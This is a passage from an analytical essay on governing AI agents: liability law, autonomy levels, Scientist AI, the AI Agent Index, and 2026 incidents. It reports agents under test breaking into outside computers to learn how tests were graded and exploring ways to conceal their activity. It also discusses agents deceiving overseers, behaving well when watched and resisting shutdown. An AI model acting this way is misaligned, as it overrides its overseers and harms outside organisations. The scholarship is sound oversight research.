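The best evidence of real integration concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust its behaviour. In the alignment chapter, Gabriel and Keeling warn that the raters may be quite unlike the model's users, and that combining their ratings can drown out minority views. The safety chapter treats the same method as a key technique for keeping AI systems under control, but it ends by accepting this criticism and calling for more participation and for raters to deliberate with one another.

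The safety chapter also addresses the claim that worry about catastrophe distracts from present harm. It acknowledges that scientists have reached no consensus on existential risk from misaligned AI, and argues that policymakers need to know about both kinds of danger to set priorities. Its example is the same training method, which researchers developed with long-term misalignment in mind and companies then used to reduce harmful outputs from current systems. The example shows that one piece of research can serve both causes, though the two may still compete for money.

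The first evidence for a division of labour is in the same chapter. Kenton, Krakovna and their co-authors define AI safety mainly by serious and fairly direct harms, such as death, injury and theft, and put attempts to broaden the field in a footnote. They leave misuse and wider social effects largely to other chapters. The reading guide in the introduction also separates the audiences, and it omits the safety chapter from its list for readers interested in governance. It recommends the chapters on alignment, safety, misuse and evaluation for technical safety, and those on trust and economic effects for governance, with access, misinformation and the environment as extras.

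Most of the authors worked for Google, which made collaboration easier than it would be elsewhere because the company could bring them together without a joint conference or a grant. Google also had a commercial interest in the subject. Within weeks of publication, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented on stage ways the company's AI could help with shopping, as Tech Policy Press' *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* recounts. This interest does not discredit the analysis, which includes several ways a developer can wrong its users. But the people most affected had little part in the analysis. Gabriel and colleagues concede that subject experts did most of the writing, and recommend participatory methods for later research.

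The report looks mostly like a division of labour between ethics and safety researchers, and in places their work seems to sit side by side without connecting. The main exceptions are the safety chapter and the four-party account. The account gives both communities a common way to describe a bad assistant, whether it deceives its user to avoid being switched off or exploits the user to raise its maker's profits.

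MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) featured the report in February 2026 as the twenty-fourth framework in a collection of AI risks. This is evidence that the report still had readers, though its authors may have gone back to separate projects.

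## 2024 to 2026: who is liable for what an agent does

In 2023 OpenAI proposed that some person or company should always be accountable for the direct harm an AI agent causes, but it didn't say who. Legal scholars have since worked on that question, and a few courts and legislatures have begun to answer parts of it.

Suppose a caterer asks an AI agent to order almond flour for a wedding and to write the menu cards. The supplier has run out, so the agent orders a cheaper blend that contains peanut. It also signs a one-year contract for weekly deliveries to get a discount. The menu cards it writes mention only almonds, and a guest with a peanut allergy ends up in hospital. The guest has medical bills, the supplier expects a year of payments, and the caterer thinks she is responsible for neither. She rents the agent from a restaurant software company (the deployer), which built it on a model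 from a large AI laboratory (the developer).

### The principal and the agent

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) analysed such problems using two older ideas, the principal-agent problem from economics and the common law of agency. A principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another whose knowledge and aims differ from hers. The common law of agency consists of rules that judges developed for people who act on someone else's behalf. Kolt, who teaches law and computer science in Jerusalem, had earlier worked with Alan Chan on IDs for AI systems.

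An employer knows less than a job applicant about the applicant's abilities, and often can't tell afterwards how well the employee did the work. Similarly, a caterer who uses a general-purpose agent to buy ingredients doesn't know whether it understands food allergies, and won't learn that it bought the wrong flour unless she checks the order. A human agent has a legal duty to tell her about a change like that. This duty is harder to apply to software because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports it accurately.

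Instructions also leave gaps. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify the platform, the products or what the agent may tell customers. Legally, a human agent should interpret such an instruction as the principal would reasonably want, and should sometimes ask. By that standard, the catering agent should have asked before it replaced almonds with peanuts.

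A human agent must be loyal too, and may not take secret profits, help a competitor or exploit the principal's confidential information. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the companies that build them do have such interests. The catering agent might favour this supplier because the supplier pays the software company for orders. One of Kolt's suggestions is to presume that an agent is disloyal until it can justify how its actions helped the user.

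American law doesn't generally regard software as an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, treats computer programs, "at present", as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt therefore uses agency law to think about the problem and leaves open whether courts should apply it directly.

### Why rewards and punishments fail on software

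Employers handle these problems by rewarding good work, supervising people and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that none of these methods transfers easily to software. Bonuses and fines have no effect on an agent that doesn't value money. A developer could train it to value money, but that would give it a financial interest of its own and create the conflict that agency law tries to control. An agent that valued its freedom might resist shutdown. Many failures, including the catering agent's, also come from incompetence rather than a motive to do harm.

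Agents are hard to supervise because they can work faster than people and in enormous numbers. Some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. A caterer who checked every order and every menu card would save little time by using an agent. Monitoring by other AI systems, which OpenAI had also suggested, may make users trust the agent too much.

This argument applies only to the software. The companies behind it care about money, and a court order to pay the guest's medical bills would give the restaurant software company a good reason to add an allergen check. If incentives don't work on the agent, that strengthens the case for directing them at the people who build and run it.

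### Inclusivity, visibility and liability

Kolt bases his own proposals on three principles. One is inclusivity, which means that an agent should consider people besides its user, as in Gabriel and Keeling's four-party account of alignment. The law has some experience with divided duties, since trustees must already treat several beneficiaries impartially. But Kolt offers more questions than rules on inclusivity, including what a company should do when two of its customers' agents negotiate with each other.

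For visibility, he draws on Chan and colleagues' identifiers, monitoring and logs, and also recommends giving outside auditors more access to the underlying models. Unlike with human employees, researchers can deliberately build a deceptive agent to test whether their safeguards catch it.

Kolt warns against simply copying agency law's liability rules. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who pointed out that principals are less likely to be liable for agents they control less, so a company could protect itself by leaving its software unsupervised. Kolt would instead consider how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources each has to remedy it. He also suggests that companies be liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an AI agent, as principals are for human agents under the *Restatement*.

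Kolt's two criteria for allocating liability may favour different parties. The caterer could have prevented the injury most easily, by reading the label on the sack, while the AI laboratory is best able to pay. Kolt doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. He identifies two difficulties with borrowing from agency law. That law limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may excuse too much when AI agents behave unpredictably. It also expects more of specialists, so large developers might avoid making specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies that do it less safely.

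### Four rules for the same accident

| Rule | What the guest has to show | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody took too little care | Whoever was careless | The evidence is mostly in the companies' hands |
| Strict liability | The agent, or a defect in it, caused the injury | Whoever the law names, often the developer or seller | Careful companies pay as well |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did something that would be a legal wrong if an employee did it | The user or deployer who put it to work | A small business may not have the money |
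| Duties on the agent itself | The agent broke the law | Nobody, unless another rule makes a person liable | Engineers have to make the agent obey |

The best-known argument for judging agents by their conduct comes from the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They note that many laws depend on intent, so if software has no intentions, a company could escape those laws by letting software do the work. They would prevent this by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or by applying an objective standard such as reasonable care, regardless of intent.

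Ayres and Balkin see little reason to be more lenient. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because an easier test would frighten people out of speaking. A language model has no freedom of speech to protect, and it can't be frightened. Ayres and Balkin insist that the responsible parties are human. In their view, people should answer for what their agents do on their behalf, for poor design, training or supervision, and for hosting a program that foreseeably endangers others. Someone who replaces an employee with software shouldn't owe less care as a result.

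But reasonable care could mean two things at the wedding. A court could ask whether a reasonable human buyer would have switched to a blend containing peanut without telling anyone, and such a buyer plainly would not. Or it could ask whether the software company designed and tested the agent with reasonable care, and a company that ran thousands of tests might well have done so. The guest could therefore win under the first standard and lose under the second. Ayres and Balkin's refusal to reduce the duty of care points towards the comparison with a human buyer. Yet when they discuss chatbots that make up crimes, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and treat the model as a badly designed product.

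*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 Rhode Island bill that proposed strict liability for the developers of certain AI models. A developer would be liable for certain injuries to third parties if its model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong) or a crime in an adult human. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, but the court would still have to compare the model's conduct with a person's.

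Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for torts that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues note a technical obstacle to extending this doctrine to AI. It applies only if the employee committed a tort, so a court would need some way of treating the agent's behaviour as tortious. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards are one way to do that.

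The supplier's claim for a year of payments depends on contract law. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms, so the caterer can't escape the contract just because she didn't know about it. She can more plausibly argue that she asked for flour for one wedding and the agent exceeded its authority. If a person buying on her behalf had done that, the supplier might have been able to sue that person. Software has no money, so either the caterer pays for deliveries she never wanted, or the supplier loses a contract it made in good faith. Either of them might then try to recover the loss from the software company.

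### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, and at least when the orders would break core laws, including constitutional and criminal law. Agents would become what they call "legal actors", a status short of legal personhood that carries legal duties but not necessarily rights.

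The alternative they fear is an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that benefits the user. Liability alone may be a weak safeguard against henchmen. If users have to pay for their agents' torts, a henchman has reason to avoid only those that are easy to detect and trace. In one of the article's scenarios, an agent in an online chat group notices that a 16-year-old has made a fortune in cryptocurrency. It fabricates pornography of him, threatens to send it to his family and classmates, and passes the $90,000 he pays through a service that hides where the money went. The boy has a strong legal claim but may never find out whom to sue. In another scenario, a president orders military agents to kill a rival candidate, and legal immunity might protect her from prosecution.

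The proposal is meant to complement liability. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that, in the most dangerous settings, anyone who wants to deploy an agent should first have to show that it follows the law. Earlier scholars had doubted that programmers could translate enough law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can read the law as it stands, though not yet perfectly. On LegalBench, a 2023 test, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly in 82.2 per cent of cases, while models recalled the rules correctly in only 59.2 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but an agent that knows the law may not obey it, or might obey it only when it detects a test.

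Built-in duties seem better at preventing deliberate lawbreaking than mistakes. A law-following catering agent would refuse to hide the peanut from the guests if the caterer told it to. But if it failed to notice the peanut, it would still print menu cards that leave it out. A guest who is harmed also can't collect damages from an agent that owns nothing, so a person or company still has to pay.

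Imposing duties on software may also revive the complaint that talk of AI agency lets developers escape responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues say they are not arguing that background liability rules should change. They also acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a better precedent in Spanish law.

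Other scholars agree that legal personhood is not the solution. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such human behind it, so she thinks enforcement matters more than legal status. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a list of factors. This is more cautious than Ayres and Balkin's presumption, and it also doesn't require personhood.

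Law-following AI began as a safety proposal. O'Keefe first set it out in 2022 in a series of forum posts, also called *Law-Following AI*, and presented it as a way to improve the long-term future. He titled one of the posts "Don't Rely on Vicarious Liability". In August 2025 more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields discussed the idea at a workshop, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). O'Keefe and Winter wrote the proceedings with colleagues including Chan and Anat Lior. Lior had earlier proposed holding people liable for AI much as employers are liable for employees.

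### The law so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

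The small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would apply easily to an agent that acts on a company's own website. It would help less with the wedding, where three parties share responsibility and each can blame another.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out the kind of defence Air Canada raised. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as disputing causation or foreseeability, or arguing that other people were at fault. The software company therefore couldn't blame the agent for the peanut, but it could still blame the caterer for not reading the label. Ordinary law still determines how liability is divided among developer, deployer and user.

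In 2022 the European Commission proposed a broader measure, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. This would have mattered to people like the guest, who can't see the agent's logs. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

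The revised Product Liability Directive remains. It expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. The guest could claim under it, but the caterer couldn't recover the cost of a year's flour, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from an agent's bad purchases.

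### Redress and deterrence

According to Kolt, the main purposes of liability are to compensate people who have been harmed and to make companies more careful. Ethics researchers tend to emphasise redress and companies' power to avoid it. Kolt cites a 2023 FAccT paper by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues for the suggestion that companies may deliberately spread responsibility along a supply chain. Safety researchers are often more interested in deterring rare disasters. California's SB 1047, which AI safety groups supported and the governor vetoed in 2024, concerned harms far larger than the wedding guest's injury, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

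In the wedding case, a rule that makes the software company pay can both compensate the guest and lead the company to add an allergen check. But this works only if the victim can trace the harm and finds it worth suing over, and if the defendant can afford to pay.

When losses are small, liability can fail both to compensate people and to deter companies. If an agent overcharges a million customers by $3 each, hardly any of them will go to court, and the company keeps about $3 million. Moffatt could sensibly pursue a few hundred dollars because British Columbia has a cheap online tribunal where people don't need a lawyer. A regulator's fine would discourage the overcharging, but it wouldn't by itself return anyone's $3.

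Liability works less well when losses are larger than a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs agents that have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 million. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent ten times that much damage on average. If the disaster happened, the victims would recover at most 1% of their losses.

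Compulsory insurance would help victims, and an insurer might insist on safety tests before selling a policy. But insurers also have limited funds, and a company that pays the same premium however carefully it behaves has little reason to improve. A cap on damages in return for quick, certain payment would suit many people with ordinary injuries but would further weaken the deterrent against a catastrophe. Kolt's two criteria can conflict here too. Making the richest party pay favours redress, but it may deter harm less than charging the party best placed to prevent it.

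The case for rules before deployment is much stronger for losses that no company could cover. One such rule is O'Keefe and colleagues' requirement to demonstrate that an agent follows the law. Even if an agent passed that test perfectly, someone would still have to pay the guest's hospital bill if it misread a label.

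## 2025: arguments over how autonomous agents should be

In February 2025, two groups of researchers argued from very different premises that nobody should build certain kinds of AI agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) approached the question as ethics researchers in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Margaret Mitchell had co-written "Stochastic Parrots" and the reply to the pause letter, and all four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, were concerned with the loss of human control. Lead author Yoshua Bengio, of Mila, is a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

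### A scale of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of a program's course the AI model controls. An office that pays invoices could use software at any of their five levels:

| Level | In the accounts office | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Summarises an invoice | People |
| Router | Sends an invoice for payment or for a query | People decide how each step works, and the system decides when to take it |
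| Tool call | Fills in the payee and amount of a transfer | People decide what the system does, and the system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | Works through the month's invoices until it has finished | People decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs its own program for paying suppliers | The system |

The researchers collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents might serve or damage, such as privacy, equity and safety. Some risks come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy, while others grow with autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code can cause a breach that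 no developer foresaw. Misplaced trust increases the harm, because a hijacker can use the information a trusted agent leaks to damage its user's finances and find new victims.

Greater autonomy also brings greater benefits, such as faster work and results that suit the user better, but Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Their argument therefore depends on the fourth level of autonomy providing most of what people want from the fifth. That is plausible, but they did not compare the two experimentally.

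Their definition also needs tightening. In their table, a system is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, but elsewhere they add that it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run programs within set limits, so the first definition would rule them out and the second would allow them.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. The incident is a strong argument for human checks, but the warning computers did not write their own code and would rank low on the scale, which suggests that a system's connections can matter more than its level of autonomy.

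### Loss of control, and an AI that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues consider the agents that leading companies want to build, which could do almost anything a person can. Nobody yet knows how to give such an agent exactly the goals people intend, and almost any goal could give it a reason to avoid being switched off. People often keep agreements because neither side can be sure of winning a fight, but that balance could disappear if agents became much more capable than people.

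Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence (AI more capable than people) above 10 per cent. But they rely mainly on the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a risk carefully before taking it if the possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown.

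They treat agency as a product of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Engineers can therefore make an agent safer by narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions or preventing it from planning far ahead.

Their main proposal is "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could help human scientists design experiments, and it could also check what agents propose to do. If the accounts agent wanted to change a supplier's bank details because of an email, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the change if the figure exceeded a limit that people had set.

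Even a system that only makes predictions can affect events, for example if its election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would have Scientist AI make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They also expect more computing power to make its probabilities more accurate, but to make agents more dangerous.

They acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it the results. Preventing this would require security measures, laws and further technical safeguards. People would also have to agree on a limit for acceptable risk. A bank might set a limit so cautious that it delays payments to honest suppliers.

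### Similar limits for different systems

Both groups treat agency as a matter of degree, expect risk to grow with it and want people to be able to overrule a system. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on safety research to warn that harmless steps can combine into a harmful plan. They compare this to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that pursues a trivial goal even though doing so harms everyone.

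But the two groups would restrict different systems. A program that writes and runs its own code is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale even if it does so badly, and its mistakes make it more worrying to them. Bengio and colleagues have less reason to fear such a program, because it lacks the skill to escape human control. A highly capable agent with a fixed set of tools reaches only the fourth level, which Mitchell and colleagues would permit with safeguards. Bengio and colleagues would place less trust in the fixed tools, because they note that even an AI confined to one computer can influence its operators. A law based on only one of the papers could miss the system that most worries the other group.

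### Oversight without a technical breakthrough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published later in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the premise of catastrophe. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They describe catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they consider, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could help establish this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

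Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations test AI systems on less important work before trusting them with anything consequential. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips if it took the order literally, but its owners would shut it down long before they gave it more power.

Narayanan and Kapoor support human oversight but, like OpenAI's authors, doubt that people can usefully approve every action. They add that companies that require such approval may lose business to less careful rivals. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and access only to the tools a task requires. Many of these measures would suit Mitchell and colleagues' semi-autonomous agents.

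Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bengio and colleagues partly over what policies a risk of unknown probability can justify. Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility of extinction a sufficient reason for precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm, than in "nonproliferation", which keeps powerful AI under the control of a few actors. They concede that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

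### Which humans are in control?

Human control can mean control by the company that sells the agent. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that large technology companies will probably control the first successful agents. These "platform agents" could use personal knowledge gathered over years to steer a user towards hotels that pay the company. The same knowledge would make it hard to switch to another agent. A platform agent could stay within the levels of autonomy Mitchell and colleagues would permit and still put its maker's interests ahead of its user's.

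Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and run on the users' own devices or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate might compare hotels across several websites, block tracking and contact a hotel directly. These agents would require affordable computing power, capable open models and competition rules to stop platforms from shutting them out.

They also describe how the technical methods that keep an agent safe could be used to control its users. A company that can train an agent to refuse dangerous requests can also train it to enforce the company's own rules, whether or not those rules are legitimate. Bengio and colleagues also mention the concentration of power, but their main proposal is for building a safe system, and it could leave that system under a large company's control.

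Kapoor and colleagues accept that a decentralised market would be riskier in some ways. Criminals could use advocates, and nobody can yet guarantee an agent's loyalty. They would require credentials and set up clearing houses to check transactions between agents for fraud, collusion and manipulation. They don't expect the clearing houses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But a clearing house that could exclude an agent from most of the market would have considerable power over its user.

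### Does governing agents legitimise them?

The strongest objection from AI ethics is that people who design rules for agents have already accepted that companies will deploy them. On this view, researchers who supply identifiers and logs are helping to sell a product that the public never agreed to. The objection builds on the complaint, from Bender, Gebru and their co-authors and later from Timaite and Castelle, that talk of AI agency hides the people responsible. OpenAI's list of research questions is an obvious target because it did not include whether to ban highly agentic systems from certain sectors.

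Rules can help companies sell a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a US law from 2000 that gave electronic signatures legal force and helped people trust online transactions. Agent identifiers could have a similar effect if they make banks willing to accept payments from agents.

The best reply is that governance can include refusing to develop some agents. Mitchell and colleagues take part in the debate about agents and doubt that software has agency in the philosophical sense, yet they call for an end to the development of fully autonomous agents. Such a ban would also require someone to check what agents can do and trace those that break the rule. Kapoor and colleagues cite both this group and Bengio and colleagues as opponents of autonomous agents "altogether". This overstates both positions, since Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents and Bengio and colleagues would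 put guardrails on agents if society insists on building them.

People harmed by agents also need evidence now, whether or not a ban comes later, so the objection is too broad to justify avoiding all work on governance. It is more persuasive against a scheme that makes agents easier to deploy but gives no regulator, business or affected person the power to refuse them.

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Eoin Higgins (2026) extended the complaint about framing to the incidents of 2026, in which agents under test broke into outside computer systems. He argued that alarmed commentators had accepted the industry's story about powerful agents, when in fact OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly. Higgins is a commentator, and his complaint is more about how people describe agents than whether anyone should govern them. The poor restrictions he describes are also a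 reason to regulate the company responsible.

### Could a capable agent avoid the records?

The safety objection is that identifiers and logs might do little against a highly capable agent that wanted to avoid control. It might behave well while people were watching, hide its aims or get people to act for it. Bengio and colleagues expect deception to be a sensible strategy for an agent that has dangerous goals but is still weaker than its overseers. Even a complete log would be of little use if the agent did irreversible damage before anyone read it.

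Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to look for deception and restrict what an agent can reach. Banks and other institutions add their own controls, so an agent would have to get past several defences. The reply is reasonable for agents about as capable as their overseers, but harder to judge for agents that are far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the advantage of seeing inside a model depends partly on how much people invest in understanding it.

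Identifiers and logs are useful even if they couldn't stop a superintelligence. A traveller disputing an agent's mistake, for example, needs a record of it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar say that credentials and protocols will not solve the problem of malicious or misaligned agents, and they suggest defensive agents as a further measure. Bengio and colleagues would also add Scientist AI as an outside check.

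### What the events of 2026 changed

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence on how likely people are to lose control of AI agents. Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, called them "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition includes failures that do not threaten human survival.

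Agents that attack another company to find out how a test is graded are pursuing a goal in a way their developer did not intend, as Bengio and colleagues feared. But this does not show that agents want to preserve themselves or could escape permanently. The incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that early tests will safely expose bad behaviour, because the tests themselves led to harm outside the laboratory. Some agents had also explored ways to alter or conceal their activity, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Outside investigators could still use the records to establish much of what had happened, although the records had not prevented the attack.

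Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which presents their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They report that the safety community has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis and expects alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to their original essay, attributes that essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, the approach he had proposed.

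The incidents provide much less evidence about whether agents will serve users or platforms, because the agents were working on their developer's tests. The response does show that AI companies still make many of the important decisions. The Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development, and that this unusual agreement made some people suspicious of their motives. Whatever their motives, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar's concern about corporate control applies to a company's decision to slow down as well as its decision to release an agent.

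The dispute over restricting development or use has narrowed slightly. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, still opposed broad limits on what companies may release. They argued that such limits burden companies for harm that other people might cause, and that rivals could match the most advanced systems within months. But they considered voluntary tests before release fairly mild and thought they could give defenders time to prepare. They also warned that neglecting resilience may later force governments into harsher and less effective measures.

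In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues preferred regulating use over development. The July attack on their own company, Hugging Face, also exposed a gap in that approach. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an internal evaluation, so a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied to them.

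## 2025 and 2026: disclosure, incidents and official rules

By early 2025 researchers had proposed identifiers, logs and audits for AI agents, but no public database recorded what developers disclosed about the agents they had released. Stephen Casper of MIT, Noam Kolt and thirteen colleagues built one for *The AI Agent Index*, published that February. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally got into other organisations' computers, which was a harder test of the proposals.

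### How the index chose its agents

The first edition covers 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. Casper, Kolt and their colleagues searched the web, research papers and benchmark leaderboards. They included systems that clearly had more of the four characteristics of agency described by Chan and colleagues than ChatGPT did at the time. Most entries had to be commercial products or open-source software that worked well off the shelf, which excluded research demonstrations. For each system, the team filled in a card with 33 fields, including the underlying model, outside testing and ways to shut the system down.

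Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, cut the list to 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, and recorded more about each. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, choose its own tools, make changes on a computer and handle several kinds of loosely worded tasks. It also had to be significant, for instance by having a developer worth at least $1 billion or being searched for at least 10,000 times. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without engineering skills, which excluded agents that companies keep for internal use. ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet browser all qualified.

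| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| State of the market on | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Agents | 67 | 30 |
| Fields for each agent | 33 | 45 |
| With a published safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| With documented outside safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |
| Developers who replied to the researchers | 36% | 23% |

Much of the rise in safety policies from a fifth to a half may reflect the change in how systems were selected rather than progress. Universities produced 18 of the first 67 systems, whereas the second edition favours large companies, which are more likely to have a policy to publish. The figure for outside testing is more discouraging, because it barely changed even though most developers on the newer list could afford it.

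Both editions depend on public documents and correspondence with developers. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They write "None found" when they found no document, and "None" only when they confirmed that something does not exist. Some companies may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private.

Five of the second edition's nine authors had worked on the first. Kevin Wei had also co-written *Visibility into AI Agents*, and Yawen Duan had co-written the 2023 FAccT paper. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, paid stipends to two of the nine, including the lead author, Leon Staufer of Cambridge. Alan Chan commented on both editions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Seth Lazar, who have both written about the ethics of AI, commented on the first.

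### What developers disclosed

The second edition covers 30 agents, each with eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself. When developers of the other agents published anything, they usually described the underlying model, from which a buyer can learn little about what the agent might do with a company's email and payment accounts.

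Developers also meant different things by safety. The big AI laboratories wrote about catastrophic risk, autonomy and misuse, while companies selling office software wrote about data security and compliance with standards. Staufer and colleagues found that most developers said little about their products' effects on society, although OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for fairness.

Identifiers were still not widely used. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven developers published details that let websites recognise their agents' requests, but six agents presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites confirm their origin. Companies that let businesses build their own agents generally left it to those businesses to tell people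 that they were dealing with an AI.

Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and sued Perplexity in 2025. Perplexity argues that its assistant works like a human one when it fetches a page for a user, and so need not follow the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. The case supports Chan and Kolt's expectation that online services would be the ones to demand identification. Identification also makes it easier for shops to turn agents away.

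Records for users were more common than identifiers. Ten agents showed detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning. For 12 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no monitoring of usage beyond a notice when the user reached a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that could carry out tasks on their own did not.

The index also shows why responsibility is so hard to assign. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that lets businesses build agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with the tool, and the customers have no way to inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting has not been enough and that structured requirements may be needed.

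### Developers who supervise agents

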